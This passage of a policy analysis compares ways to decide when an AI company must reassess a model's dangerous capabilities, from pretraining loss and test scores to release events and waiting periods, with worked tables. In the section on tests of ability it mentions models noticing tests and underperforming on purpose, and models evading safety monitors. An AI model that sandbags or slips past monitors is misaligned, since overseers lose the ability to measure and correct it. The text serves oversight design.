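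Anthropic may return to numerical measures for a different purpose. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October 19 roadmap treats the speed of AI research as a policy question in its own right, alongside safeguards for particular models. Any limit on that speed would require a measure of progress, and Anthropic would again have to decide whether to count post-training.

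## Other ways to decide when to reassess a model

Instead of using effective compute, a company could schedule its assessments by pretraining loss alone, scores on tests of ability, events such as a release, or the calendar. Much of the recent writing on these measures is about slowing AI development. Under a development limit, a company can't go past some point until it has met a condition, whereas an assessment trigger only requires it to find out what its model can do. The same measure can be used for both, but some objections to limits, and one defence of them, don't apply to triggers.

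### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. Davidmanheim reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quoted the idea approvingly, but that three other people at OpenAI soon replied to critics that it was not yet a specific proposal.

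A company could space assessments by the same measure, testing its models each time the loss fell by a fixed amount, say 0.02 on OpenAI's scale. It would need no baseline curve or exponent. At the rates Cotra and Denain found, OpenAI would have had to run an assessment about every 11 months until February 2026 and about every seven weeks since then. Even seven weeks may be too long, because Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities within a range only 0.02 wide, and a model could pass through all of it between two assessments.

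*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki named with the measure: it is hard to compare between companies, it is detached from actionable evaluations, it misses advances outside pretraining, and its floor is unknown. The comparison problem, which arises partly because models split text differently, hardly affects a company that is only spacing its own assessments. Larsen and colleagues, who write for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for comparison. Detachment from evaluations matters less for a trigger than for a limit, because a trigger only has to start the evaluations.

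The unknown floor is harder to deal with. Suppose the loss can never go below 0.6. A fall from 0.90 to 0.88 then removes 7% of the distance to the floor, while a fall from 0.66 to 0.64 removes a third of it. Each fixed step would represent more progress as models improved, and the trigger would stop working once the loss was less than one step above the floor. A company could shrink the steps as the loss fell, but it would have to guess where the floor was.

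The main problem with using loss is that it misses advances outside pretraining. Kaplan made this the first of three objections to a limit based on loss. The OpenAI models differ widely in ability at the same loss, and Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If Anthropic had scheduled its tests by loss, neither of the two later models would have needed one.

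Kaplan also objected that a company could easily make its loss look worse, for example by changing how it trains. Another objection was that a limit on pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise tasks, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

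Both objections are weaker against a trigger for assessment than against a limit. A limit can stop a company's main project for months, so avoiding it is worth a lot of money. An assessment takes staff time but lets training continue, so a company has little reason to redesign its training to avoid one unless it expects the model to fail.

Larsen and colleagues also worry about gaming. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company has hidden. Even then, it may be unclear what counts as gaming. For example, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once instead of only the next one, and this could change its loss.

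Their other main objection is overhang. Under a limit, researchers would keep discovering better methods without using them, and the company could apply them all at once when the limit lifted, or someone could steal them. A trigger avoids this problem because it never stops training. But Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a model could cross one of the most important capability thresholds without its loss changing.

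They still support the limit because a delay is worth having unless faster progress later outweighs it, and because companies could improve a flawed standard over time. Ivanov also considers a cap on perplexity better than nothing, though it could at most halve the speed of progress if the results for open-weight models carry over to the leading companies.

This defence fails for a trigger. A limit that covers half of progress still slows a company down, but a trigger with the same coverage misses a model that becomes dangerous through the other half. At the rate Ivanov found, an open-weight developer whose models' loss did not improve would cover nearly half the gap between GPT-4o and o1 in a year without triggering an assessment.

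### Tests of ability

On November 30, Don't Worry About the Vase complained that Anthropic preferred capability evaluations to perplexity but had not named a concrete alternative. Four days later, Kaplan named three measures that, according to 凤凰网, companies would track alongside loss: the model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

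A company could use the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure overall ability, and reassess whenever a model scored 10 points above the last one it had assessed. A 10-point gain takes about seven months at Epoch AI's trend for the leading models, and about four at Anthropic's recent rate. Under this rule, the Sonnet models would have needed one new assessment, when Sonnet 3.7 came out. If GPT-4o had been the last model assessed, o1 would have needed a new assessment immediately.

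An index of general ability can still miss a jump in a single dangerous skill, and a company can't calculate it properly until late in training. The score also depends on the test conditions. An Epoch AI article on compute-based policy, written with a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, showed that OpenAI's o3 did much better with tools than without them. A company could keep a model below the trigger by testing it with fewer tools or less time to reason. Companies usually want high scores for the models they sell, which discourages this, but they don't have that incentive for a model that only their own staff will use.

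A longer time horizon is easy to understand. If each doubling triggered a reassessment, current models would need one about every 3.6 months. However, skilled people have to be timed on each new task, and the tasks are biased towards software, so a doubling is a poor guide to biological weapons capability.

The most direct trigger is a cheap automated test in the dangerous field. The company runs it on saved copies of the model and starts a full assessment when the score has risen by, say, 10 percentage points since the last full assessment. On a test of 200 questions, an unchanged model would gain 10 points by chance about 2% of the time. A company that ran three such tests every week would get three or four false alarms a year. It could avoid most of them by repeating the test with new questions before bringing in the experts.

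The tests are a bigger problem than chance. A model that already scores 95% cannot gain 10 points, so the company would have to reassess any model with a nearly full score or write a harder test. A test can also miss a rise in ability if the model refuses to answer or if the test doesn't cover the skill that improved. Companies choose their own questions, so a lax company could choose questions on which scores hardly change.

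Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising when someone is testing them. That would undermine every trigger in this group, because a model that notices a test might underperform on purpose. This risk is a good reason to include Kaplan's measure of monitor evasion. If a new model gets past the company's monitors noticeably more often than the last one, the company should reassess it and put less trust in its low scores on other tests.

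AI's effect on research speed describes a company, not a model, so it is better suited to adjusting a schedule than to triggering a single test. If research doubles in speed, a company could halve the time between assessments. Anthropic has begun to publish related figures on how much of its research is done by AI. Outsiders would have trouble checking the speed-up itself, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed.

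### Events and stages

A company can test at fixed points in a model's life, so that it doesn't have to measure progress to decide when to reassess. The simplest such rule is to assess every major model before release. Anyone can see when a model is released and ask for the results, and the rule applies whether the improvement came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or better tools.

By the time a company releases a model, however, its staff may have used it for months. First internal use is an earlier and safer point, but it is vaguer because researchers try out unfinished models all the time, and the company has to decide when that counts as use. A company can also get around either trigger by calling a much stronger model a minor update or calling months of daily work an experiment.

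Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They also run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points they choose and justify themselves. The code's examples of triggers are time, training compute, stage of development, user access, compute used to run the model, and affordances (what the model is able to act on). It sets no multiple for any of them.

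The last three examples are useful because they cover improvements that involve no training. Epoch AI points to Claude Code, which gives a Claude model tools that make it far better at programming. A company that treated new tools as a trigger would test the model with those tools, even though its parameters had not changed. But each company picks its own trigger points, so two companies could both follow the code and test at very different times.

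Stages within reinforcement learning would also be good times to reassess a model. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which scored 10% on a mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. The run took about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining. A developer that tested every 2,000 steps would have seen the score rise by an average of 15 points between tests, instead of finding the full 61-point rise at the end.

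A company could also set a multiple for reinforcement learning alone, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it limited the scope of its sabotage report to models with less than five times as many training episodes. According to Epoch AI, the compute used for reasoning training was then growing tenfold every three to five months. At that pace, a fivefold trigger on compute would have required an assessment every two to three and a half months. The number of episodes is easy to track during a run and to audit afterwards, but it doesn't measure how much the model learned. If a company found a way for its model to learn twice as much from each episode, the model would reach the same ability with half as many episodes.

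Total training compute, with no adjustment for better methods, is still worth recording. Epoch AI notes that auditors can check it after training and that it means the same thing at every company. Epoch recommends using compute to identify which models deserve scrutiny, not to predict what they can do. The total must include all the compute used to develop a model, though. Generating synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model, and a company could leave out such work, or the compute used for a larger model that taught a smaller one.

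### Fixed dates and waiting periods

A fixed date, like the six-month limit in Anthropic's current policy, is the hardest trigger to dispute, but it doesn't depend on how fast models improve. A company can also time its work around the date by finishing a report just before a strong model is ready.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without adequate human control. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the speed limit as one of five principles that Amodei wants in legislation. The others include risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside companies.

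The wait delays a particular use of a finished model. It doesn't by itself require a test, but it gives testers time to assess the model. A one-month round of testing, which was Anthropic's target, fits comfortably into 60 days. The wait would not protect against a model that became dangerous before training ended, or against theft of the model.

The proposal also depends on what "much stronger" means. As with "significantly more capable" in Anthropic's policy, a company could advance a long way in small steps unless it had to compare each new model with the last one that had gone through a wait. Even then, the company would have to choose whether to measure strength by loss, test scores or judgement.

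Outsiders could check a waiting period more easily than an effective-compute multiple. Larsen and Dean want companies to log all their computation. Each entry for internal use of a model would show which model ran, when, and which research jobs it started. An auditor could search the log for research done with the new model before the waiting period ended. Larsen and Dean believe that, with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error in a company's compute figures to about 6% even if the company tried to cheat. They suggest publishing a summary as often as every two weeks.

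Larsen and colleagues point out that waiting creates its own overhang, because companies accumulate stronger models that they have not yet put to use. Faisal reports that Anthropic tried another kind of delay in late November, when it put off pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement. This postpones the next model but doesn't help decide when to test the current one.

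### One model under every trigger

An example shows the differences. Suppose a company finishes assessing a model on January 1. On March 1 it begins a new reinforcement-learning run on the same pretrained model, with ten times as many episodes as before. The run ends on April 12 and adds 10% to the model's total training compute. Staff start using the new model on May 1, and the company releases it on June 15.

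The new model scores 15 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its time horizon has grown from 8 hours to 20. Its score on a quick test of cyberattack skills has risen steadily from 40% to 70% during the training run, but its score on a similar biology test has risen by only 3 points. These numbers are invented but plausible. Epoch AI reports that o1 scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and guesses that o1's extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute.

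| Trigger | Change since the last assessment | When an assessment is due |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold training compute | 1.1-fold | Never |
| Fourfold effective compute, based on pretraining loss | None | Never |
| Fall of 0.02 in pretraining loss | None | Never |
| Rise of 10 points on the biology test | 3 points | Never |
| Rise of 10 points on the cyberattack test | 30 points | March 15 |
| Fivefold reinforcement-learning episodes | Tenfold | March 22 |
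| Rise of 10 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 15 points | April 12 |
| Doubling of the time horizon | 2.5-fold | April 12 |
| First internal use | New model in use | By May 1 |
| Public release | New model on sale | By June 15 |
| Six months since the last assessment | Six months | July 1 |

The dates for the index and the time horizon assume that the company measures them only on the finished model. The table omits Amodei's wait because it triggers no assessment. If the company judged the new model much stronger, the wait would keep staff from using it for AI research until some time between June 11 and July 11.

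Suppose the model becomes dangerous when it reaches 60% on the cyberattack test, which happens on March 29. Only two of the triggers come before then. Even the earlier one, on March 15, gives the testers only two weeks for a full assessment that takes about a month. The company would have to pause the run when the quick test set off the alarm, or set the alarm to go off much closer to the last assessed score and accept more false alarms. Reinforcement learning can improve a model so quickly that even a good trigger doesn't stop it from passing the danger point before the assessment is finished, unless the company is prepared to pause training and wait for the result.

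A company that ran only the biology test would have concluded that nothing had changed, which shows the risk of relying on a single test. It could instead start a full assessment as soon as any one of several triggers was met, such as a rise on a quick test in any dangerous field, a fivefold increase in reinforcement learning, or first internal use. If none was met by a fixed date, it would start one anyway. That would mean more assessments, some of them unnecessary. But the triggers fail for different reasons, so a company would find it harder to miss or deliberately avoid all of them.

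In the table below, "with access" means that an outsider would need the company's internal records or models.

| Trigger | Covers post-training | Usable during training | Comparable across companies | Checkable from outside | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute, based on pretraining loss | No | Yes | No | With access | No |
| Pretraining loss | No | Yes | With shared text and units | With access | No |
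| Total training compute | Its cost, not its benefit | Yes | Yes | With access | Partly |
| Amount of reinforcement learning | Its amount, not its benefit | Yes | Roughly | With access | Partly |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes | Only late | With the same tests and tools | Released models | Partly |
| Time horizon | Yes | Only late | With the same tasks and tools | Released models | Partly |
| Automated tests in a dangerous field | Yes | Mainly late | With shared tests | With access | Partly |
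| First internal use | Yes | No | With a shared definition | With access | Partly |
| Public release | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Fixed date | Yes, at the next date | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company publishes a report | Mostly |
| Waiting period after training | Yes | No | With a shared definition of "much stronger" | With access | Partly |
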